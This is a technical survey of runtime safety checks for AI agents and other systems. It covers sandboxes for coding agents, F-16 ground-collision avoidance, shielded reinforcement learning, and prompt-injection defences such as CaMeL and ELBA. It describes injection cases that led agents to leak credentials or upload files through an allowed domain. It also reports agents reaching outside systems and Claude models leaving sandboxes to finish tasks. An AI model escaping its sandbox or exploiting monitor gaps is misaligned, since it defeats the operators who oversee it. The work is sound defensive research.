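Ethereum can undo an interrupted program's effects because they are all entries in the ledger. An AI agent that reaches a time limit may already have sent three emails out of five, and no system can unsend them. The limit may also miss work that the agent has handed to another process, whereas gas covers every program that a transaction calls.

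Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that the standard for an aligned AI model should include halting, meaning that the model always reaches a final state after finitely many steps. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, or whether its outputs satisfy some standard for every input. But developers can construct infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. They therefore argue that alignment, including the guarantee of halting, should come from a system's architecture rather than from a later test of an arbitrary model.

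The halting requirement is easy to meet, because a counter can stop any agent after a fixed number of steps. It doesn't make the rest easy, though, as this program shows:

```
read a number n
if n is even, greater than 2, and not the sum of two primes:
    delete the file
stop
```

The program stops for every n, but deciding whether it can ever delete the file still amounts to deciding Goldbach's conjecture. Because the program always stops, we can settle the question for any one input by running the program on it in isolation, but this doesn't settle it for all inputs.

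Building from safe operations, as Rust's type system does, is a better idea, but it requires a property that is preserved when operations are combined, such as memory safety. Harmlessness often isn't preserved, since reading a private file and sending a message may each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file's contents. Melo and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on finding a standard of alignment that is preserved when operations are combined, which is much harder than making a machine halt.

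### The price of a time limit

A fixed limit on running time makes many questions decidable. To find out whether a program deletes the file within its first T steps, we can run it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no check that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

Suppose that D is such a check. It takes a program and a limit, and always determines correctly whether the program deletes the file within that limit. Now consider this program:

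```
run D on this program with the limit T
if D answers "safe":
    delete the file
otherwise:
    do nothing
```

If D quickly answers "safe", the program deletes the file within its limit of T steps. If D quickly answers "unsafe", the program does nothing. D is wrong in both cases. D can be right only if it takes so long that the program reaches its limit before it can act on the answer. The program is then safe for its first T steps, and D can correctly answer "safe", but only after about T steps of work.

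The word "about" allows for the slowdown from running D inside another program, which is a constant factor on standard models of a computer. The program is short because it consists only of D, a few extra lines and the number T, and even a limit of a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. A check can therefore take an enormous amount of time even when the program is short.

The theorem also explains why the finite memory of real computers helps so little. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it hasn't deleted the file after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever, so the question is decidable in principle. But with only 64 bits of memory, running the machine that long could take 2^64 steps, or more than 500 years at a billion steps per second. An ordinary laptop has over a hundred billion bits. Pérez-Acle shows that a check that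 is always right about such machines needs about 2^m steps in the worst case, and roughly as much memory as the programs it judges.

A faster check must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The eBPF verifier stops when it reaches a million instructions, and the kernel then rejects the program. The no-delete rule is fast whatever the limit, but it refuses some safe programs. Neither contradicts the theorem, which concerns checks that give a correct yes or no for every program. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so such a check may still be fast on most programs.

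If the answer must be exact, running the program in a sandbox that blocks deletion takes at most a constant factor more computation than the best possible advance check, and it also does the program's useful work. An advance check still has an advantage when stopping halfway would be harmful, as it often is for an agent whose earlier actions can't be undone.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Coding agents write and run programs on their users' computers, and developers now commonly confine them. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's agent Codex has no network access by default, and an operating-system sandbox typically limits it to the folder it is working in. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in the current folder and sends network traffic through a proxy, a separate program that enforces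 a list of approved domains. Both limits are necessary. An agent tricked by an attacker's instructions could send out the user's secret keys if it had open network access, and it could escape the sandbox and reach the network if it had open file access.

These sandboxes replaced permission requests, which Claude Code originally made before every write, shell command and network request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of them. Some of these approvals were probably mistakes, because users paid less attention the more requests they saw, so the rate of false alarms was probably lower than 93%.

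In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often with a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. These figures suggest that coding agents can do most of their work inside a few fixed limits, but they don't show which sandbox is best, because the companies measured different things among their own users.

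When Haugland's team compared agents with and without the sandbox on an internal benchmark, the sandboxed agents kept repeating a blocked command without asking for wider permissions. The team then changed the error output to show which restriction had blocked the command. Agents recovered much more smoothly and their scores improved significantly, though Haugland doesn't give the scores. As with the eBPF verifier, how much trouble a refusal causes depends partly on how well the program's author can understand it.

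The remaining interruptions can also lead people to weaken the sandbox, so a sound check with too many false rejections can end up providing little protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is an interpreter, so this exception permits almost anything. One user had given standing permission to start a second copy of Codex without restrictions.

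OpenAI responded by having a separate agent review each request to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped for the user only three times. But the reviewer isn't sound. In tests with artificial cases, it missed about 10% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by transferring data without permission. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, and note that it isn't shown what an agent does inside the sandbox.

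### Allowed channels and forgotten ones

A sandbox is most valuable when nobody recognises an action as harmful. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak without any need to judge intentions.

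A sandbox helps much less when the harm goes through a channel that the agent needs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own service, which the product requires. An outside report described how hidden instructions in a user's file led Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy that enforced the restriction let the upload through because the domain was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that each request to its service uses the session's own credentials.

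Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything that anyone can do through it. Operators can write narrower rules, as in that repair, but rules about accounts and addresses don't check the content of a message. An honest email to a customer and a fraudulent one can have the same sender, recipient and length. Policies on strings have the same difficulty. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that any sandbox that allows outbound network traffic can leak whatever data the agent can read.

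An agent can also affect things outside the sandbox through files, since a program outside may later run or act on what the agent has written inside. Cursor's rules on Apple computers therefore forbid changes to the folder where Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, keeps scripts that it runs automatically. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's built-in file tools run outside it. The sandbox also has to be active before anything runs. Three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code involved code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project.

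In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems from environments that the companies believed were closed. A guarantee about a sandbox covers only the channels its designers included in their model. When a sandbox runs ordinary software, a gap they missed may go unused for years unless an attacker looks for it. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. It has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. An operator should therefore expect a capable agent to find gaps even when no one has asked it to look.

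Isolation can also make gaps harder to notice. Companies that wanted to use Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only event logs to read afterwards. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used components that separate one program from another were dependable, and the weak points were mostly in its own new code. The part that failed in the Cowork leak, for example, was a proxy its engineers had written.

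## Runtime monitors with a safe fallback: ground-collision avoidance and shielded learning

When a sandbox refuses a deletion, the file stays where it is. A monitor that prevents car crashes has to step in while the car can still stop before the wall. It also needs a fallback action, such as braking, for the system to take in place of the one the monitor refuses.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have a standard design for this, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network or even a human pilot, does the normal work. It performs well, but nobody has verified it. A safety controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and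 two sets of brakes. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used it in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule. At regular intervals, the decision module checks whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. If so, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise the safety controller takes over immediately. It can still keep the machine safe, because the previous check showed that it could recover from any state the machine might now be in.

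The complex controller does not need to be verified, because the analysis only has to cover the worst it can do in one interval and what the safety controller will do afterwards.

The guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every cycle. The original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip to protect them from malware that has infected the complex controller.

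### Braking before a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). After the monitor intervenes, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, and the car travels 10 m in that time. It then slows by 5 m/s every second, so it stops after 4 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it covers another 40 m. The monitor must therefore intervene by the time the car is 50 m from the wall. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the distance is:

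```
d = v × t + v² / (2 × a)
```

The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at a steady 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks. The monitor must intervene at any check that finds the wall less than 52 m away, because by the next check the car would be too close to stop.

When the monitor brakes at 50 m, the driver may have been about to brake anyway, perhaps harder. The intervention was then needless, which is the equivalent of a false rejection. How often this happens depends heavily on the deceleration that the designer assumes:

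| Assumed deceleration | Distance at which the monitor must intervene |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m |
| 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m |

A designer who wants the guarantee to hold on wet roads might assume a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². On a dry road where the brakes achieve 5 m/s², the monitor then takes over up to 40 m before it needs to. If the designer assumes 5 m/s² and ice reduces the actual deceleration to 2 m/s², the car hits the wall at more than 15 m/s. The assumed deceleration is part of the trusted base, and a more cautious value makes the guarantee hold on more roads but also causes more needless interventions.

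Designers face the same choice when they model other road users. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. This assumption avoids many interventions, but the guarantee fails if the other driver swerves.

The fallback must also end in a state where the system can safely stay indefinitely. Braking to a stop meets this requirement for a car in front of a wall, but not for one in the fast lane of a motorway.

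Some fallbacks are too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 fighter aircraft with neural network controllers provably avoided collisions within the group, even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar approach, in which the system stores the latest recovery path it has computed and found safe, and can switch to it at any time.

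### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, focused on a target, or unconscious after a tight turn. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) counts 23 pilots and 29 aircraft that the US military lost from 2000 to 2013 in accidents the system could have prevented. The Air Force installed Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in late 2014.

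The pilot acts as the complex controller. The safety controller is an autopilot with a single manoeuvre: it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of 2009 NASA slides by Skoog, explains how the system decides when to act. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now, allowing for a short delay, the roll, the pull-up and the climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust. The system also scans a digital map of the terrain ahead, divides it into sections by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each section. This over-approximates the terrain, since most of the ground in a section is lower than its highest point. If the predicted path meets this profile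 plus a safety buffer, the autopilot takes control and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Auto GCAS first prevented a crash in 1995, during testing. Suplisson reports that an undetected fault made an automated bombing system roll an F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet (about 150 m). Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, and the aircraft levelled out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second after Auto GCAS did. Engineers later calculated that his recovery alone would have reached its lowest point 185 feet below ground level.

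### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and then it can't prevent any collisions. Suplisson describes an earlier US Navy warning system that gave so many nuisance warnings that pilots generally disabled it before takeoff. An introduction to collision avoidance from the FAA VAIL project adds that constant needless recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot, which would create a new danger.

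The designers therefore had to find out when a recovery stops being a nuisance. In 1997, test pilots triggered the same recovery at progressively lower altitudes and rated their anxiety after each run. The designers measured how much time remained before the recovery would no longer clear the ground. They set the boundary at 1.5 seconds, so Auto GCAS takes over only when less time remains. They based this boundary on how the pilots felt, unlike the 50 m in the braking example, which comes from physics.

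Automation made this late trigger possible. A system that only warns the pilot has to leave the pilot time to react, so it must warn earlier and more often. In the braking formula, a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond needs 80 m instead of 50 m.

The quality of the fallback also affects how often a monitor intervenes needlessly. Suplisson notes that a cargo aircraft climbs so poorly that it would have to start climbing miles before a high mountain. A monitor that could only pull up would therefore interfere with a lot of safe flying. If the aircraft can also turn away, the monitor can wait until the last option is about to disappear. NASA tested this on a small drone that could escape left, right or straight ahead, and there were no nuisance activations. There were several highly disruptive ones when the team disabled the left and right turns. The extra escape routes prevented these without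 making the monitor any less cautious.

### Is Auto GCAS sound?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The page is undated but mentions the system's transfer to the F-35 in 2019. Before the system entered service, testers sorted past F-16 ground-collision accidents into nine categories and flew 48 tests across them. They estimated that Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft and pilot in 98% of those accidents. The testers were part of the project's own team, but the aircraft saved since then suggest that the system works well.

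Auto GCAS isn't strictly sound, though. Its predictions depend on the map, the sensors and the model of the aircraft, as with any such monitor. More importantly, a conservative check would step in when uncertain, but Auto GCAS takes over only if there is "reasonable certainty" that doing so won't make matters worse, and otherwise leaves the pilot in control.

The system can still be sound with a late trigger. If the brakes achieve 5 m/s², a monitor that intervenes at 50 m prevents every collision that one intervening at 90 m prevents, but the later monitor has no room for error. With Auto GCAS, the designers gave up most of the margin that would have protected pilots from prediction errors to get a system that pilots would leave on.

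The rule to do no harm also shows why "when in doubt, refuse" isn't always cautious. Under the no-delete rule, refusing to run a program can't delete a file. But a sudden 5 g pull-up could injure someone or cause a crash, so a monitor that triggers one in every uncertain case may be less safe than one that does nothing. A monitor is sound only if its fallback is safe every time the monitor uses it.

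LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose how regulators could approve such a system for light civilian aircraft. They wrote the report as contractors for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it isn't FAA policy. They accept that some collisions will still happen, either because the system isn't designed to prevent them, because its attempt to avoid the ground fails, or, in a few cases, because the system itself causes the danger. To measure the benefit, they divide the risk of a collision when the system is installed by the risk when it isn't. If a fleet would have had 100 collisions without the system and has 16 with it, including those the system caused, the ratio is 0.16.

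They argue that the system "does not need to be perfect" to be worth approving, but they set stricter limits on the harm it causes than on the harm it fails to prevent. They propose that it fail to clear the terrain at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and that false activations create a risk of collision at most once in 100,000 hours in cruise and once in 10,000 near airports. They also suggest suppressing activations during takeoff and landing, when a false one would be most dangerous. For nuisance activations, they propose a goal of one per 1,000 hours in cruise over mountains, but would allow up to one per ten hours of continuous flight very close to mountainous terrain.

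Suplisson reports that the system had no nuisance activations in the F-16 tests. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, write that some nuisance activations should be expected in military use. The F-16 tests probably didn't include every kind of flying that pilots later did.

### Shields for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. An agent learning to avoid lava in a game may fall into it many times first, but similar failures would be unacceptable in a factory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference paper 2018) proposes a monitor called a shield, which works both during training and afterwards. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let the agent choose and replace the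 action only if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, the designer needs a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has a strategy that keeps it in safe states forever, whatever the environment does.

In a simple example, a tank's level must stay between 0 and 10 litres. Each minute, an open tap adds 3 litres, and people draw 0, 1 or 2 litres. The level therefore rises by 1 to 3 litres if the tap is open and falls by up to 2 if it is closed. The shield requires an open tap at levels 0 and 1 and a closed tap from 8 to 10, and it lets the agent choose from 2 to 7. At level 1, it stops the agent from closing the tap even in a minute when nobody draws water, so it sometimes intervenes needlessly.

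Now suppose people can draw up to 4 litres a minute. Level 0 isn't safe, because the tank may run short even with the tap open. Level 1 isn't safe either, because the tank can drop from there to level 0. The same reasoning rules out every level up to 10, so no shield exists, and nothing the agent does can guarantee safety in this environment.

The tank's designer knows how much water people can draw, but in most real environments designers have to estimate such facts from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields from estimates and still proves a guarantee. The method tries each action many times in a simulator and calculates an interval for the probability of each outcome. If an action never fails in 10 trials, a standard 95% interval still includes failure rates up to 31%, compared with about 0.4% after 1,000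 trials without a failure.

The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within those intervals. It allows an action only if the total risk stays within a budget, the largest acceptable probability of ever breaking the safety rule. Suppose the budget is 5%. An action leads to a dangerous state with a probability of at most 10%, and from there the agent will break the rule 30% of the time even if it acts as safely as possible. If the action doesn't lead to that state, the risk is 1%. The total risk is at most 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%, so the shield allows the action. If there is less data and the probability of reaching the dangerous state could be as high as 20%, the total could reach 6.8%, so the shield blocks the action.

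Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits exactly the strategies that are safe for all probabilities in the intervals. This makes it sound and complete for its model, which is possible because the part of the model that matters for safety has finitely many states. Its needless refusals come from uncertainty about the environment, and more data can reduce them.

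They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Every shield they could build met the required safety level. The agents earned low rewards with few samples, but with many samples they earned almost as much as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the required level.

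A simpler method used for comparison treats the estimated probabilities as exact. Its agents often earned high rewards, but they frequently fell below the required safety level when samples were small or moderate. Choosing a shield by reward alone would therefore have favored the unsafe one.

Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation almost half the time. The main evidence for the new shields is therefore the proof, which holds with 95% confidence if the model includes everything relevant to safety.

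When the environment is a program, designers may not need to estimate anything. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of a small grid world with a single command. In one of its worlds the agent must cross slippery ground next to lava, and in another it must avoid an opponent. The shield is designed for the worst the opponent could do, so the agent can learn the task instead of how to escape.

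### Agents that use software tools

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object that shielding can't simply be applied to agents built on language models. Shielding requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, and they argue that this knowledge is inherently unavailable for the environments of such agents. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can send a customer the same complaint 10,000 times to see what happens, and the next customer may respond differently.

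This seems right for people and other companies' systems, but too pessimistic about software the operator controls. A database can undo an unfinished transaction exactly, and a version-control system can restore yesterday's code. With these tools, the operator knows what the fallback will do, even if nobody can predict what the agent will do.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are harder to handle because they leave the monitor no fallback. Operators can create one by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes, or by moving deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. The monitor can then cancel the message or restore the file. But holding messages makes an agent wait longer for any reply it needs before it can continue.

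Stopping the agent can also be harmful. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. If it deletes the old records before copying them and the monitor stops it halfway, the shop loses its orders. A better check, based on the switching rule from the Simplex architecture, is whether there would still be a safe way to stop after the agent's next step. The monitor would block the agent from deleting the old records until it had copied them, confirmed that the copy was complete and switched the shop to the new database. The shop could then keep running wherever the agent stopped. Someone has to specify which states are safe to stop in, which is feasible for a database but much harder for a negotiation.

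Some jobs have no safe stopping point. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that visits care-home residents, checks whether they have drunk enough and brings them water. The system blocks a visit to one room because of a clinical procedure. This protects the procedure, but if nobody else checks on the resident, skipping the visit may be more dangerous than making it. For such jobs, the fallback has to do a minimal version of the work, such as alerting a nurse and confirming that the nurse has responded.

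Bensalem and colleagues propose that when conditions are no longer suitable, the system should restrict the agent's plan or hand over to a human. A handover works only if the situation stays safe until the human is ready. In the braking formula, a reaction time of 5 seconds raises the distance from 50 m to 140 m. An agent's supervisor may take an hour to answer a message, so either the monitor would have to intervene very early, or the agent would have to wait in a state that stays safe that long.

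A capable agent may also depend on the monitor's assumptions more often than a pilot does. Pilots want to avoid the ground, so errors in the F-16's terrain map rarely matter. An agent that gets better results close to a limit will learn to work there. If it learns that the monitor always intervenes at 50 m, it may drive at full speed until then, and any error in the assumed deceleration could cause a crash. The late trigger that suited pilots would therefore be risky for such an agent, but a wider margin would bring back many of the needless interventions that the F-16's designers worked to remove.

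## Checking the programs that AI agents write: CaMeL and typed agents

An agent may email a contract because its user asked it to, or because it followed instructions on a web page. The action is the same either way, so a monitor that checks only the action can't distinguish the two cases. It also needs the source of the agent's instructions and data. Sources are easier to track if the agent writes its plan as a program, because the program specifies which values go into each action.

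### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

A prompt injection attack places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as the file that led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should obey.

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, gives an agent an ordinary job, called a user task, and plants instructions for a different job, called an injection task, in the data the agent will read. Researchers then count how many user tasks the agent completes and how many injections it resists. The Slack suite, which simulates a workplace chat system, has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which make 105 pairs.

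### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence called CaMeL, which splits the agent into two language models with ordinary software between them. Suppose the user writes, "Send the budget to the address Maria gives in her latest email."

1. The planning model sees this request and a list of tools, but none of the user's emails or files. It writes a program:

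```
mail    = latest_email(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("Which address does she give?", mail)
budget  = get_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. At the second line it passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
3. The interpreter keeps a record for every value of where it came from and who may receive it. The address came from Maria's email, and the budget came from a file that, say, only the user and two colleagues may read.
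4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter applies a policy written for that tool. The policy might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

Suppose an attacker has forged Maria's email and added an instruction to delete all the user's files. The planning model never receives this instruction, and the reading model can't delete anything even if it is fooled. At worst, the reading model returns the attacker's address. The policy then blocks the email, because the attacker isn't among the people who may read the budget.

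The policy also blocks the email if the real Maria gives a new private address, which is a false rejection. CaMeL is therefore a conservative check relative to its policies, which are part of its trusted base. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that its guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

CaMeL's records also make confidentiality easier to enforce. A monitor can't detect a leak by observing a single run, but it can detect when a value derived from a secret is about to reach someone who isn't allowed to have it. Checking for this over-approximates leaks, because a value can be derived from a secret without revealing anything about it, but it turns the requirement into a safety property.

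In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite the earlier figure of 67%. They blame many of the failures on policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. They suggest giving harmless reads only a basic check and keeping the full checks for actions such as payments, but they don't test this on AgentDojo.

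CaMeL is designed to prevent data from steering the program, so it doesn't suit tasks that require this. The planning model has to write the whole program before anyone has read the data, so it can't plan for "do everything on the list in Maria's email", where the list determines which tools to use. Tracking down a software fault is also difficult, because each result suggests the next step.

### ELBA: agents that write well-typed Haskell

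*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets the agent read data and then decide what to do next, but controls it by making it write in a language whose types can express a policy. The paper's system, ELBA, uses Haskell, in which a program's type records what effects it can have on the outside world, such as writing files. The developer sets the type that the agent's program must have, and ELBA runs only programs that have that type.

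In their main example, an agent compiles bibliographies, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer gives the agent three functions, which search DBLP, fetch an entry, and append an entry to a file. The fetching function returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the appending function accepts nothing else. Only the developer's library can create such values, so the agent can't turn text it made up into one. The agent's program must have the type `BibIO ()`, which allows these three operations and any computation without outside effects. A program like this one passes:

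```
do ids     <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   entries <- mapM dblpFetchBib ids
   appendToBibFile (earliest entries)
```

Here `earliest` stands for code the agent writes to pick out the oldest entry. If the agent instead calls `writeFile`, Haskell's standard function for writing files, the program no longer has the type `BibIO ()`, so the type checker rejects it.

ELBA sends the type error back to the model, which tries again. Failed attempts do no damage, because ELBA checks each program before running it. In the AgentDojo tests, each request for a program needed 0.1 retries on average, and the model ran out of retries in 7 of 2,688 runs. Those programs were short, so these results don't show that an agent could write something as large as Bun with so few retries.

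Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, never returns a rejection to its planning model. They worry that the model could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the check accepted it. But if a check is sound, no number of attempts will get an unsafe program past it. Retries become dangerous when the check has a gap, like the bug in Rust's compiler that cve-rs exploited, because each rejection helps a capable agent look for the gap.

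Zhou and colleagues also compared ELBA with an ordinary agent on 100 bibliography tasks. The ordinary agent, which had a web search tool, got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA's agent wrote 925 citations and made no such errors. But the types guarantee only that each entry comes from DBLP, so an agent could still cite a real paper on the wrong subject or leave out the most important one.

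An agent's program can also call another agent. For example, it might pass the first search result to a subagent, which decides whether to refine the search. Because the call is part of a `BibIO` program, the subagent's program must have a `BibIO` type too. A parent can give a subagent a stricter type, such as one that forbids all outside effects, but not a looser one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that queries the model, type-checks the answer, and runs the answer only if it passes. The proof makes no assumption about what the model writes, so the guarantee would hold even if a capable model tried to break it.

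The guarantee depends on the type checker and the developer's library. Haskell also has a few loopholes, including a function that hides file access inside a computation that appears to have no effects. ELBA can close them with a restricted version of the language called Safe Haskell. Bun needed thousands of unsafe blocks, but ELBA's agents don't need such loopholes because the developer's library performs the risky operations for them.

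### ELBA and CaMeL on the same tasks

In the AgentDojo tests, ELBA enforced its policies mainly at runtime, through a Haskell library called LIO. LIO keeps a label on the running program that summarises the data the program has read. If the program reads an untrusted web page and then tries to do something that requires trusted data, LIO stops it. The tests therefore evaluated the runtime monitor more than the type checker.

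Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack suite with four models. Without attacks, the systems completed the following numbers of tasks out of 21:

| Model | ELBA with policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA without policies | CaMeL without policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

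Without policies, CaMeL completed 61 of 84 tasks across the four models, about the same as ELBA's 64. With policies, CaMeL completed 20 and ELBA 37. CaMeL keeps its planning and reading models separate even without policies, so most of the loss on this suite came from the policies rather than from that separation. ELBA's advantage may also come partly from its policies, which follow a new style that Zhou and colleagues designed. ELBA took about three times as long to run.

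Both systems resisted all 105 attacks with every model, even without policies, so these attacks can't be used to judge whether the policies work. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case for ELBA. They removed a subagent's real task whenever it read the planted instructions, so that it would carry out those instructions instead. Up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but ELBA resisted all 2,940 with policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed each one and found no violation.

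With the policies that provided this protection, ELBA completed only 40% to 48% of the tasks in this test, depending on the model, compared with 67% to 76% without them.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a sound check is useful even if it makes many false rejections, because whatever it approves can go ahead and a person can decide the rest. The person would then see fewer requests. But people who have learned that most rejections are false may approve the remaining requests without much thought, as Claude Code's users seem to have done.

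### Labels that only tighten

CaMeL, ELBA and SPA all rely on information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where data with that label can go. In APPA, a system described by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a label consists of a set R of people who may receive the data and a level of trust t. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets this label:

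```
(R1, t1) combined with (R2, t2) = (R1 ∩ R2, min(t1, t2))
```

When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may receive both may receive the result, and the result is no more trusted than the less trusted piece. If an agent reads a file meant for Ana, Ben and Chen and then an unvetted public web page, whatever it writes next may go only to those three people and is untrusted.

Reading more can only shrink R or lower t, so the agent gradually loses permissions. Researchers call this label creep. An agent that reads a salary file may later be unable to post the canteen menu, even though the menu has nothing to do with salaries.

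Language models make the problem worse. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow each variable separately. But a language model may draw on anything in its context when it generates a word, so a sound tracker has to assume that each word depends on all of that context.

FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces label creep by keeping some data out of the planning model's context. When a tool returns a list of emails to a planner that has read only trusted data, FIDES puts each subject line and message body in its own labelled variable. The planner can refer to a variable without seeing its contents, so the planner's label doesn't change. AgentDojo doesn't specify which data is secret or trusted, so the FIDES tests used inferred labels. Scores on AgentDojo therefore depend partly on how researchers label the tasks.

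Girrens and Wang measured how label checks affect SPA's performance. Like CaMeL, SPA writes a complete plan before it reads any data, but it also checks the labels throughout the plan before any tool runs. SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The completion rate fell mainly because plans used outside data in actions that required trusted data. But the checks also reduced the success rate of a standard attack to zero.

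### How much can better system design help?

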